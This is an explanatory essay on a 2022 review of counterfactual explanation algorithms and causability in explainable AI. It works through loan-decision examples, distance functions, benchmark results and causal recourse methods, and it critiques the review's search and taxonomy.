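# The review by Chou, Moreira and colleagues of counterfactuals and causability in explainable AI

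## What the review is, its terms and how its literature was gathered

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. Some of these methods produce counterfactual explanations, which tell a person how the inputs would have to differ for the system to decide otherwise. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactuals and causability in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed the algorithms that generate these explanations. Their main claim is that almost none of the algorithms is based on a formal theory of causation, and that people therefore cannot rely on them for a causal understanding of a decision. They omit the "almost" in the published abstract, writing that current algorithms "cannot promote causability to a human decision-maker". Causability, a central concept in the review, is a term from medical AI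 for how well an explanation gives a person causal understanding.

### Authors and publication history

Yu-Liang (Leon) Chou, Catarina Moreira, Peter Bruza, Chun Ouyang and Joaquim Jorge posted *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as a preprint on 7 March 2021 and revised it on 8 June. The journal *Information Fusion* published the article online in November 2021 and in volume 81 (2022), pages 59 to 83. All the search figures below come from the June preprint.

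A figure caption in the preprint refers to "this thesis", which suggests that some of the text was first written for a dissertation. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT) profile page *Leon Chou* fits this. It lists the first author as a current PhD student in information systems, with the taxonomy paper as his first piece of research and a benchmark for counterfactual explanations as his second. So the review grew out of doctoral work, though perhaps not out of a finished thesis. QUT's page *Chun Ouyang* lists five doctorates that Ouyang has supervised to completion, none of them on counterfactuals, though another of the authors may have been Chou's main supervisor. The same page lists LINDA-BN, a probabilistic method for explaining black-box models that four of the review's five authors published with others in 2021, so they were building explanation methods as well as reviewing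 them.

Moreira, the second author, had moved to QUT to join Bruza's team, and she and Ouyang are co-founders of its explainable-AI laboratory, the XAMI Lab. In a profile by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024), she traced her interest in human-centred AI to volunteering with a small boy who ignored his toy robots and wanted her to read him a book. She also said that her work in XAI had felt like "hitting a wall" because there was no way to compute causality and communicate it to people. QUT's *Catarina Pinto Moreira* records two QUT grants of $10,000 in 2021, one of them to investigate causality in XAI, and the preprint's acknowledgements name the same two schemes.

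### The basic terms, in a refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its past loans and uses it to decide new applications. A woman with an income of $30,000 and debts of $8,000 applies, and the network rejects her application. Neither she nor the loan officer can find the reason by inspecting the network, because the decision depends on thousands of numerical weights, and hardly any of them represent something a banker would recognise. The network is a black-box model, which is a predictive model whose internal workings a person cannot readily follow.

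One way around the problem is to test the model from the outside. The bank can resubmit the application with an income of $31,000, then $32,000, and note where the answer changes. This works as well on a decision tree or a secret formula as on a neural network because it needs only inputs and outputs, and researchers call such methods model-agnostic. If the network approves the loan at $34,000 with everything else unchanged, the bank can tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of $34,000, which is a counterfactual explanation. Cutting her debts to $3,000 might also have changed the decision. A single refusal usually has many such explanations, and much of the difference between algorithms is in how they choose among them. Chou and colleagues sort the algorithms into seven categories.

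The explanation is true of the network, and anyone with access can check it by submitting the altered application. It may not hold in the applicant's life, because the algorithm changed one input and held the others fixed, which she cannot do. If she takes a better-paid job, her income rises to $34,000 but her time with her current employer drops to zero, and the network may reject her again if it also uses that input.

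A second problem is that the network may have picked up a spurious correlation, a link between two things of which neither causes the other. Perhaps people with a landline repaid more often because they tended to be older and more settled. Getting a landline would then help an applicant get the network's approval, but it would be a poor explanation of why people repay loans. According to the review's published abstract, popular algorithms have a similar problem. They deliver spurious correlations instead of cause and effect, and the resulting explanations can be suboptimal, wrong or biased. The landline does cause the *network's* answer, though, so an explanation can be causally right about the model and causally wrong about the world. Calling an explanation "causal" does not settle which of the two a person wanted to know about.

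### Causability and its measurement

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) introduced causability in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*. They defined it as the extent to which an explanation brings a human expert to a required level of causal understanding effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction in a given setting. They modelled the term on usability, which covers measurements of how well a product serves its users. Causability was meant to do the same for explanations.

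They distinguish causability from explainability, which in their technical sense means highlighting the parts of a model and its data that contributed to a prediction. A program can do this without an audience, but causability requires someone to understand the explanation, so they call it a property of a person and explainability a property of a system. In the loan case, the sentence about $34,000 might give the loan officer, who knows how income and job tenure vary together, a fair causal grasp of the refusal and give the applicant a false one, even though the algorithm and its output are the same. On this definition, an algorithm's causability can't be judged from its code alone, without specifying who is to understand the explanation and for what purpose.

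In the same article, Holzinger and colleagues connect a person's understanding back to the algorithm. They argue that the causability of a machine's explanation can be measured only if the explanation rests on a causal model, which most machine-learning algorithms lack, or if someone defines a mapping between the machine's model and one that a human can understand. A demand that XAI algorithms have causal grounding, meaning that their explanations derive from a formal theory of causation, follows naturally from the first condition. The second is more permissive, because an algorithm with no causal model could still qualify if somebody showed how its terms correspond to the user's own causal understanding.

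Later in 2019, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller proposed the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. It is a questionnaire adapted from the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. The paper's definition of causability refers to "a user", where the earlier definition referred to a human expert, so it can include loan applicants.

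As an illustration, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital applied the scale to the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, cholesterol, blood pressure and the like. The statements, shortened, and the doctor's ratings were these:

| Statement | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
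| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3. I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4. I needed no support to understand | 5 |
| 5. The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6. I could use the explanations with what I know | 3 |
| 7. I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| 8. Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 |
| 9. I needed no further references | 4 |
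| 10. The explanations came promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, which divided by 50 gives a score of 0.86. Since the lowest possible rating is 1, scores range from 0.2 to 1, and a respondent who is neutral throughout scores 0.6.

Only statements 1 and 5 mention causes. Someone who strongly disagreed with both and strongly agreed with the other eight would still score 0.84, barely below the Framingham result, while reporting no causal understanding. All ten statements are also worded so that agreement is favourable, so a respondent who agrees with everything out of politeness gets a perfect score. Brooke's scale instead alternates praise and complaint. None of the statements tests whether the respondent's understanding is correct, which Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge by describing their aim as measuring the user's *perception* of an explanation's usefulness. They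 also warn that such ratings give only an order, so the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" need not equal the step from "neutral" to "agree", which makes adding them up questionable. When they published, a proper evaluation study was still under way.

Later researchers have treated the scale with some caution. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) places it among instruments designed more for brevity than for "absolute validity". *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version, for which a panel of experts judged each statement. The researchers removed statement 8, which fell below the panel's cut-off, leaving nine. They kept statements 1, 3 and 5, which scored slightly low, but made the wording simpler and clearer. Two of those three are the statements about causes, so the causal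 part of the questionnaire may be the part people find hardest to define precisely.

None of this counts directly against Chou and colleagues, who wrote a literature review and judged algorithms by the theories behind them, without using questionnaires. But their conclusion about causability is an inference from how an algorithm works to what a person could learn from it. The Framingham example shows that these can differ widely, since a doctor gave a statistical prediction tool the top mark for help in understanding causality. Either the doctor's own medical knowledge supplied the causal model, or the scale recorded a feeling of understanding, and a questionnaire of this kind cannot show which.

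### The search

Chou and colleagues asked four research questions: which theories underlie counterfactual approaches to XAI, which algorithms use counterfactuals to give people causal explanations, what a system needs to promote causability, and which problems remain open. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, which index the journals and proceedings of many publishers, and IEEE Xplore, the library of a single publisher, the engineers' association IEEE. Their query combined terms for artificial intelligence with terms for explanation and counterfactuals.

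A query like that returns many irrelevant papers, since researchers in every area of AI explain things. To narrow the results, Chou and colleagues used topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together in them. They chose latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and infers from the words which topics most likely produced them.

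They fitted four topics and kept two. The preprint reports that they then selected 240 records by hand from the papers under those two topics, with 125 from IEEE Xplore, 85 from Scopus and 30 from Web of Science. The number of algorithms they finally reviewed is less clear, because the preprint's text gives 26 in one section and 18 in the next, while its summary table lists 25.

Topic modelling lets a small team work through far more abstracts than its members could read, but it still requires judgement. The analyst decides how many topics to fit, and someone has to interpret the lists of words the software returns before discarding any of them. Fitting five topics instead of four would have assigned some papers to different topics. The final selection, made by hand, depends entirely on judgement.

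Chou and colleagues followed PRISMA, a reporting standard under which reviewers state how many records they found, dropped and kept at each stage. For Scopus, however, the preprint gives 116 records before the removal of duplicates and 709 after it. Removing duplicates cannot increase the number of records, so at least one figure is a mistake, possibly a lost digit in the first. The final count of 85 may still be correct, but readers can't tell how strict the later filtering was, since 85 is about 12 percent of 709 but 73 percent of 116.

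The gaps in coverage probably matter more than the arithmetic. Chou and colleagues did not check the bibliographies of the papers they found for other relevant work. Reviewers commonly do this because it catches papers that use different terms, and this field's vocabulary was unsettled. Someone writing about advice to rejected applicants, or about the law on automated decisions, might describe the loan example above without using the words in the query. Chou and colleagues also left out Google Scholar, which covers far more preprints and theses than the three databases do. Machine-learning researchers often post a method as a preprint months before it is formally published, so a search without preprints misses some of the newest work. The preprint of the review acknowledges limits to the search.

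They also excluded papers on causal machine learning. This was reasonable, because much of that work is about learning causal relations from data, and a review of how to explain the decisions of existing models needs a limited scope. But the exclusion affects the main claim in a way that the missing preprints do not. A researcher who had built a counterfactual method on a formal theory of causation might well have presented it as causal machine learning, and they would then have excluded the paper without assessing its causal grounding. The review can still be right about each algorithm it examined, but it probably understates how common causally grounded methods were in 2021, and the reported numbers don't show by how much.

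## How to classify and score a counterfactual algorithm

In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou and colleagues sort algorithms by the main theoretical idea behind them and record which of five desirable properties each one has. Both steps are easier to follow after working through one algorithm in full. The method that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter published in 2017 with Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell is a good example because many later algorithms build on its basic form.

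### Wachter's method

The method searches for the counterfactual x' that minimises

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

where x is the actual case, f(x') is the model's output for the counterfactual, and y' is the output the person wants. The squared term is a penalty for missing that output. The distance function, d, measures how far the counterfactual lies from the actual case, and λ sets the weight of the penalty against the distance.

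For d, Wachter's team recommended dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies, and adding up the results. Suppose five customers earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 thousand. The median is 40, the customers' distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the median of those distances, 10, is the MAD. The MAD would still be 10 if the top earner made 900 thousand, so a few very rich customers do not distort it.

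Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 70. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 60. She could gain the missing ten points with 10 more in income, 5 more in savings or a mix of the two. If d is the sum of the changes (the L1 distance), the extra savings are the nearer option, at 5 against 10. But if d divides each change by the feature's MAD, and the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for savings, the rise in income measures 10/10 = 1.0 and the rise in savings 5/4 = 1.25. The applicant then learns that an income of 50 would get her approved.

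Other distance functions give still other answers for the same applicant and the same lender:

| Distance function | Income +10 | Savings +5 | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of the changes) | 10 | 5 | Savings +5 |
| L1 with each change divided by the MAD | 1.0 | 1.25 | Income +10 |
| L2 (straight-line distance) | 10 | 5 | Income +2 and savings +4, at 4.47 |
| L∞ (largest single change) | 10 | 5 | Income +3.33 and savings +3.33, at 3.33 |

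Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) explain the pattern geometrically in *Benchmarking Instance-Centric Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*. On a graph of two features, the points at a given L1 distance from the applicant form a diamond, and at its corners only one feature has changed. The nearest counterfactual tends to fall on a corner, which keeps the explanation short. The points at a given L2 distance form a circle, which has no corners, so the nearest counterfactual usually changes both features. But the circle is smooth, which makes the search easier.

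Dividing by the MAD keeps the distance from depending on the units, as the plain L1 distance does. Without it, if the lender recorded savings in hundreds, 5,000 would count as 50 and the nearest counterfactual would switch to income. But the division also makes the explanation depend on other customers. If the MAD of savings were 6 instead of 4, the extra savings would measure 0.83 and the applicant would be told to save more, though nothing about her or the lender's formula had changed. Dividing by the MAD also treats a feature that varies a lot between people as one that a single person can easily change, which is doubtful for income. And if more than half of the customers have no savings, the MAD of savings is zero and the division is impossible.

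The weight λ affects the result too. With the MAD-scaled distance and a target of 70, a λ of 0.01 puts the minimum at an income of 45, which scores 65, so the lender would still refuse. Gaining the remaining five points would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty. A λ of 0.1 gives an income of 49.5, and a λ of 1 gives 49.95. In practice, a program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to the target. If the lender has a hard threshold, the target has to be slightly above that threshold.

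### The seven categories

Chou and colleagues call Wachter's method instance-centric, meaning that it searches for a point near the original case. Instance-centric algorithms differ mostly in their loss function, the quantity that the search minimises. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for several counterfactuals at once, and its loss function combines a penalty for the wrong output, the MAD-scaled distance and a reward for variety. The reward is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between each pair of counterfactuals, where similarity is 1/(1 + distance). For two counterfactuals, this equals one minus the square of their similarity. In the loan example, raising the applicant's income to 50 and raising it to 51 are 0.1 apart, so the reward is 0.17. Raising her income to 50 and raising her savings to 15 are 2.25 apart, so the reward is 0.91.

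FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) is also instance-centric, but it measures closeness differently. It links similar real cases into a network and finds the shortest path from the applicant to an approved case. According to *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021), the path lengths depend on how dense the data are in each region. A path through situations many customers have been in counts as shorter than one through situations hardly anyone has been in.

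Constraint-centric algorithms treat the search as a set of conditions to satisfy. MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations) rewrites the model, the distance function and any restriction, such as "age stays the same", as logical formulas. A solver then determines whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, and the program narrows that distance until it finds the nearest one. Unlike trial and error, this guarantees that no nearer counterfactual exists, up to a small tolerance. Despite its name, MACE needs a model that can be written as formulas, so access to inputs and outputs is not enough.

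CERTIFAI, a genetic-centric algorithm, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It starts with a population of random candidates and keeps the ones that get a different decision and lie closest to the original case. It makes new candidates by swapping features between these and changing some values at random, then repeats the cycle many times.

The regression-centric category builds on LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear equation to a model's outputs around one case. CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression) first searches the model for the smallest changes to the case that reverse the decision. It then fits a regression equation around the case and uses those changes to improve the equation and to show users how far off its estimates are.

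Game-theory-centric algorithms build on SHAP, which uses a rule for dividing a game's winnings among its players to assign each feature a share of the credit or blame for an output. SHAP-C ranks the features by these shares and replaces their values in that order until the decision changes. Suppose the lender's average customer has an income of 50 and savings of 12. The applicant's income then accounts for −10 points and her savings for −4. SHAP-C starts with income, and replacing her 40 with the average of 50 is enough for approval.

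Mark Keane and Barry Smyth used case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by adapting the solutions of old ones. Their method first collects pairs of past cases that are nearly identical but received opposite decisions. For example, the lender might have refused a customer with an income of 41 and savings of 10, but approved another with an income of 51 and the same savings. The pair differs only in income, so the program gives the new applicant an income of 51 and checks that the lender would approve her.

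Algorithms in the probabilistic-centric category use a statistical model of the data to decide which counterfactuals are likely. C-CHVAE uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each case into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The algorithm makes small changes to the compressed version, rebuilds a full case each time and stops when the decision changes. Because the network has learned which features tend to occur together, a rebuilt case that gives an applicant a higher income may also give her a longer time in her job.

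### Five properties and their conflicts

Chou and colleagues score each algorithm in one row of a table. The row records the kinds of data the algorithm handles, whether its code is available, how it searches, and whether it has each of five properties. Proximity means that the counterfactual is close to the actual case, and sparsity means that few features change. Plausibility requires immutable features, such as religion, to stay the same. Diversity means that the algorithm offers varied alternatives, and feasibility means that people could reach those alternatives in practice. A separate column covers causal grounding.

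Many other researchers call a counterfactual "plausible" only if it resembles real data, which is a stronger requirement. A counterfactual that gives an applicant a high income but no employer changes no immutable features, but few real applicants look like that.

Proximity conflicts with most of the other properties. Moreira and colleagues write that a small distance means fewer changed features, but in the loan example this depends on the distance function. Under L2, the nearest counterfactual changes both features, and the sparse alternative is further away. Ruling out changes to a feature never brings the nearest counterfactual closer and can push it further away. In the loan example, ruling out changes to savings doubles the L1 distance from 5 to 10. Diversity can also increase distance, since a second counterfactual can't be nearer than the nearest one. The nearest counterfactual is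 also right at the lender's threshold, so an applicant who follows the advice exactly and then has one unexpected bill would be refused again. As of 2022, no algorithm could guarantee proximity, practical advice, diversity and stable results at once.

### Problems with the taxonomy

The categories overlap. Chou and colleagues file GIC (Generalized Inverse Classification) under constraints, although it uses genetic search. They file SHAP-C and the earlier algorithm SEDC in different categories because the two rank features differently, although SHAP-C reuses SEDC's search procedure. SEDC is filed under regression. DiCE is even harder to classify, because the name alone doesn't show which kind of search a researcher ran. The original DiCE used gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss function downhill. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*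 (2022) describes DiCE as a library of three algorithms, which use random sampling, a fast look-up of training cases and a genetic algorithm.

The preprint also gives the number of categories as six but lists seven, and its description of the genetic category doesn't match the entries in its table. The number of algorithms was already uncertain, and Moreira and colleagues later gave another figure, 23. The table marks DiCE as feasible but not plausible. This is odd given the definitions, because nobody can in practice follow advice to change an immutable feature. Moreira and colleagues, most of whom also wrote the review, state that DiCE ensures plausibility.

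Most of the overlap arises because "theory" covers several separate choices: what to minimise, how to search for the minimum, and whether to use real cases or a statistical model of them. Genetic search is a search method, while constraints mostly determine which counterfactuals to allow, so an algorithm can easily have both. Some researchers classify by search alone, separating numerical optimisation, heuristic search and methods that pick out existing cases. *NICE* (2021), which introduced a competing algorithm, puts DiCE under gradient descent and Growing Spheres in a neighbour-based family, whereas Chou and colleagues call both instance-centric. Sorting by search is more useful to a programmer who needs to know whether an algorithm will run on a given model. Chou and colleagues wanted to find out which theories the field relied on, and their categories work reasonably well for that, as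 long as nobody treats them as exclusive.

### The authors' own benchmark

A tick in a table records what a designer built into an algorithm, and the results may differ. Moreira and colleagues tested four instance-centric algorithms on a decision tree, a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) and a neural network. Besides DiCE and Wachter's method, they chose Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from the case until one gets a different decision, and Prototype, which steers the search towards a typical example of the desired class. The version that *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2024 covers 25 datasets. The preprint of September 2022 gives detailed results for five, with 20 cases from each and five runs per case. These are the averages for the neural network on the two datasets with only numerical features:

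| Algorithm | Breast cancer: L1 distance | Features changed (of 30) | Diabetes: L1 distance | Features changed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 1.35 | 2.46 | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.04 | 12.06 | 0.31 | 5.17 |
| Prototype | 9.83 | 29.60 | 2.60 | 6.78 |
| Wachter | 24.84 | 30.00 | 5.79 | 8.00 |

DiCE and Growing Spheres found a counterfactual in every run. Wachter's method found one in 75 percent of runs on the breast cancer data and 55 percent on the diabetes data. Prototype found one in 25 percent of runs on the breast cancer data and 45 percent on the diabetes data.

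Wachter's method is supposed to minimise distance, with a distance function that favours sparse answers, yet it changed every feature and produced counterfactuals about 24 times as far from the original input as those of Growing Spheres on the breast cancer data. Moreira and colleagues argue that it takes the first branch of a decision tree that leads to the other outcome, however large the change. That may be what happened, but a search that ends so far from a known nearer answer has failed to find its minimum. The fault could be in the software or its settings rather than in the formula. A similar pattern appears in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), where Wachter's method usually changed more features than DiCE or Growing Spheres did. On a set of radar measurements with 34 features, it changed 29.91 on average, against 2.23 for DiCE and 13.95 for Growing Spheres.

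Moreira and colleagues also conclude that the type of model has little effect on the counterfactuals, and the published abstract repeats this for the 25 datasets. The preprint's figures are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. On the breast cancer data, Growing Spheres changed 1.73 features for the decision tree, 7.36 for the random forest and 12.06 for the neural network. For Wachter's method and Prototype, the distances were identical to two decimal places across all three models. Models this different are very unlikely to have exactly the same boundary between benign and malignant, so those two programs were probably responding very little to the model.

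Moreira and colleagues' most persuasive evidence comes from one patient in the diabetes data, a woman of 34 with a body mass index of 34 and seven pregnancies, whom the decision tree classed as diabetic. Growing Spheres, which had the best distances, changed her age to 39. Wachter's method changed her age to 81, her body mass index to 67 and her number of pregnancies to 17. DiCE reduced her skinfold thickness from 33 to 9.9 millimetres and did not change her age or number of pregnancies. Average distances would not have revealed the problem with the first two counterfactuals, and Moreira and colleagues recommend that people inspect individual counterfactuals as well as the scores.

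But DiCE had an advantage, because the researchers had specified which features it should hold fixed. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* describes Growing Spheres as able to exclude immutable features from its search, and that setting would have stopped it from changing the patient's age. Whether an algorithm is plausible in the review's sense can therefore depend on how it is used, which a yes-or-no entry in a table can't show. DiCE's counterfactual is not much use to the patient either, since she can't make a fold of skin two thirds thinner at will.

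The benchmark by Moreira and colleagues also tests only four algorithms, whereas Mazzine and Martens (2021) had already compared ten on 22 datasets in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*. The Moreira benchmark's close look at how the algorithms reach their answers is more useful than its ranking.

### Additions since early 2021

Researchers still use the algorithms in the review as points of comparison. *ACE* (2025) introduced a sampling method and tested it on eight datasets against Growing Spheres and MOC, a genetic algorithm that the review also covers. The largest gaps in the review's list are in the kinds of data and the properties.

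Changing one feature at a time makes sense for a loan application but not for a photograph, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Researchers therefore use generative models, which produce whole new images. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* surveys three kinds: variational autoencoders; generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to detect the fakes; and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. These fit the existing probabilistic category, though diffusion models were barely used in this field in early 2021. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2024) surveyed 14 methods for graphs, which are networks of linked points, such as the atoms in a molecule. A counterfactual for a molecule might add or remove a chemical bond, and it is not obvious how to compare that with a change of 10,000 in income.

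A refused loan applicant has only one other outcome to aim for, but a program that recognises handwritten digits has nine alternatives for every image, so a target must be chosen. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on all possible target classes, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and found that the choice of target is a critical factor that researchers have seldom examined. Any description of how an algorithm was scored should include this choice, which none of the five properties covers.

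Robustness is also missing from the five properties. A robust counterfactual still leads to the desired decision after a small setback, such as the applicant's unexpected bill, or after the lender retrains its model on new data. By 2024 the subject had its own survey, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*. Robustness conflicts with proximity for the same reason as feasibility does, because a margin of safety takes the applicant further from where she started.

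In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) ask whether "counterfactual" means the same thing in explainable AI as in causal inference, the study of how to establish cause and effect from data. They offer a formal definition broad enough for both fields and find that researchers in the two fields share the core idea but generate, evaluate and use counterfactuals differently.

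## How to check an algorithm for causal grounding

Chou and colleagues gave causal grounding its own column in their table of 25 algorithms, and only one algorithm has a tick in it. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they spread the reasoning from that column to their conclusion over several sections, but it comes down to four steps:

1. People can understand an explanation properly only if it has causability, meaning that it gives them causal understanding.
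2. An explanation has causability only if it is built on a formal theory of causation, such as Judea Pearl's.
3. With one exception, the algorithms have no such theory behind them.
4. The algorithms therefore report spurious correlations instead of causes and effects, and cannot promote causability.

Anyone can check the third step by reading the papers that introduced the algorithms. Reading them can't settle the second step, because it is a claim about people.

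Chou and colleagues don't make clear how strongly they mean their conclusion. In the preprint's abstract, they write that the algorithms "cannot" promote causability, but in their answers to the research questions, they write "might not". The easiest version to defend is in the closing section, where they say that the algorithms can't give people causal understanding without a risk of biased, suboptimal or wrong explanations.

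### The refused loan as a causal model

Pearl, a computer scientist, represents causes and effects with a structural causal model. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes the model's four parts: observed variables, unobserved variables, a function that produces each observed variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the unobserved variables. The unobserved variables account for whatever the observed causes don't explain.

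In the earlier example, the lender requires income plus twice savings to reach 70, and the applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 10, scored 60. Suppose that people who earn more also save more, so that savings = 0.3 × income + u. Here u stands for everything else that affects savings, such as rent and spending habits. Pearl's method works out what would happen if she earned more in three steps:

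1. **Infer the unobserved factors.** An income of 40 would normally produce savings of 12. She has 10, so her u is −2.
2. **Intervene.** Set her income to 40 + x, whatever determined it before. The equation for savings stays as it was.
3. **Predict.** Her savings become 0.3 × (40 + x) − 2, which is 10 + 0.3x, and her score becomes 60 + 1.6x.

The score reaches 70 when x is 6.25. According to the counterfactual explanation, she had to earn 10 more, which is 60 percent more than she needs.

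Now suppose that better-paid jobs are in expensive cities, and each extra unit of income lowers her savings by 0.3. If she follows the advice, her income will be 50, her savings will be 7 and her score will be 64, so the lender will refuse her again. To be approved, she would need to earn 25 more than she currently does.

In both cases the original statement about the model's inputs stays true, but it doesn't describe her position after a raise, because her savings change too. The advice to save 5 more works in both, because nothing else in the model depends on savings. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proved more generally in *Algorithmic Recourse* that changing only the features a counterfactual explanation names guarantees the better decision only if those features don't affect any others.

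### Whether the correlations are spurious

Algorithms such as Wachter's method change an input and run the model again. This is an experiment on the model, and it shows what causes the model's output. The fourth step of the argument assumes that an algorithm without a causal theory reports spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow for these algorithms.

Some researchers have formalized this idea. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) treats the classifier itself as a causal model with two levels, in which the inputs cause the output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same idea to brain scans. If a classifier misses a tumour, the method looks for roughly the smallest change, to the fewest pixels, that would make the classifier report one. Both papers rely on a formal theory of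 causation, but they assume that the inputs are causally independent, so neither has equations linking one input to another.

That assumption is harmless when explaining a classifier but not when advising a loan applicant. Chou and colleagues' criticism is therefore too broad as a description of what the algorithms reveal about a model, but their warning about using the results as advice is sound. Their explanation of the problem, that popular tools approximate the black box instead of reflecting how it works, fits LIME better than Wachter's method, which queries the black box itself.

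### Recourse, the exception

The algorithm with the tick is Recourse, which Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. It is named after algorithmic recourse, which is advice on actions a person can take to get a better decision from a model. The algorithm searches for the action that takes the least effort, rather than for the nearest counterfactual, and treats each action as an intervention in a structural causal model.

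The loan calculation was easy because the equation for savings was given. A real lender would have only its records, which might show that people with higher incomes have more savings, but not why. Perhaps older customers both earn more and have had longer to save. In that case, a better-paid job would leave the applicant's savings at 10, and she would need the full 10 in extra income. Karimi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an expert can supply the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and that no hidden factor affects several variables at once.

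They prove that even with a correct causal graph and any amount and kind of data, nobody can in general guarantee that an action affecting other features will work without knowing the true equations. The proof uses two models that differ only in how they produce one variable. In some cases, the first sets this variable to a random whole number between 0 and K, and the second sets it to K minus that number. Every value is equally likely in both models, so no survey or randomised experiment could tell them apart. But for a person whose random number is 0, the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts K.

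One of the two ways to handle this uncertainty in recourse is the individual approach, which assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over many functions that fit the data to get a range of possible outcomes for the person, then chooses the easiest action that leads to approval with a safety margin.

The group approach makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features the action doesn't affect, so it skips the first of Pearl's three steps. In the loan example, suppose u is positive as often as it is negative. Half of the people with an income of 43.75 would reach a score of 70, and without a safety margin the group approach would recommend that income. The applicant would score only 66 if her u stayed at −2. The individual approach suits her better if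 her u is −2 because of her spending habits, but the group approach may suit her better if the cause is a car repair she had to pay for this year. Karimi and colleagues likewise say the choice depends on whether the unobserved factors stay the same between applications.

They tested both approaches on simulated loan applicants with seven features, modelled on a German credit dataset. The table shows the percentage of recommended actions that led to approval under the true equations:

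| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate, linear equations | 19 | 80 | 94 |
| Single estimate, flexible equations | 41 | 87 | 92 |
| Recourse, individual approach | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recourse, group approach | 94 | 95 | 100 |

The extra reliability requires more costly actions. For logistic regression, the average cost of the recommended action was 18.0 with the individual approach and 23.7 with the group approach, against 15.8 for a method that knew the true equations. In a smaller test whose noise violated the individual approach's assumption, the group approach succeeded every time and the individual approach succeeded 95 percent of the time.

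These tests covered only causal methods, and all of them had the correct causal graph, which a real lender might not have. Karimi and colleagues left out ordinary counterfactual explanations because it was unclear how to measure the effort they require. For example, if a rise in income would also change a person's savings, should keeping her savings the same count as extra effort? The results are good evidence that a causal method should allow for uncertainty about its equations, but they don't show how often the other 24 algorithms in the review's table would mislead people.

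### Whether Recourse was the only one

Chou and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, Recourse was the only model-agnostic algorithm that tried to use Pearl's framework. Two earlier methods cast doubt on this claim, and neither appears in the preprint's references.

In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) argue that statistics alone can't make a counterfactual feasible. For example, nobody can follow advice to get a master's degree without getting any older, though it may look realistic because plenty of people of the same age have one. They propose a new distance function. If a feature has known causes, the function compares its counterfactual value with the value those causes predict, rather than with its original value. It uses the ordinary distance for features whose causes are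 unknown, so a partial causal model is enough.

They compared their methods with CEM, which keeps counterfactuals close to the training data. One test used income data they had sampled so that older people were more likely to have low incomes. The counterfactuals were supposed to raise a person's income without lowering their age, and to raise age whenever education rose. CEM met such constraints about 40 percent of the time, and never on one of the simulated datasets. The causal methods did better on all three datasets, though two of the three methods had been given the constraints in advance.

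Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera objected that this method never infers a person's unobserved factors. In the loan example, it would treat the applicant as an average saver. With distances scaled by the MAD, it would suggest an income of 43.75 and savings of 13.125, but at that income she would have only 11.125. They also warned that the distance function discourages changes to any feature that has causes. This pushes the search towards features without causes in the model, often ones like age and birthplace.

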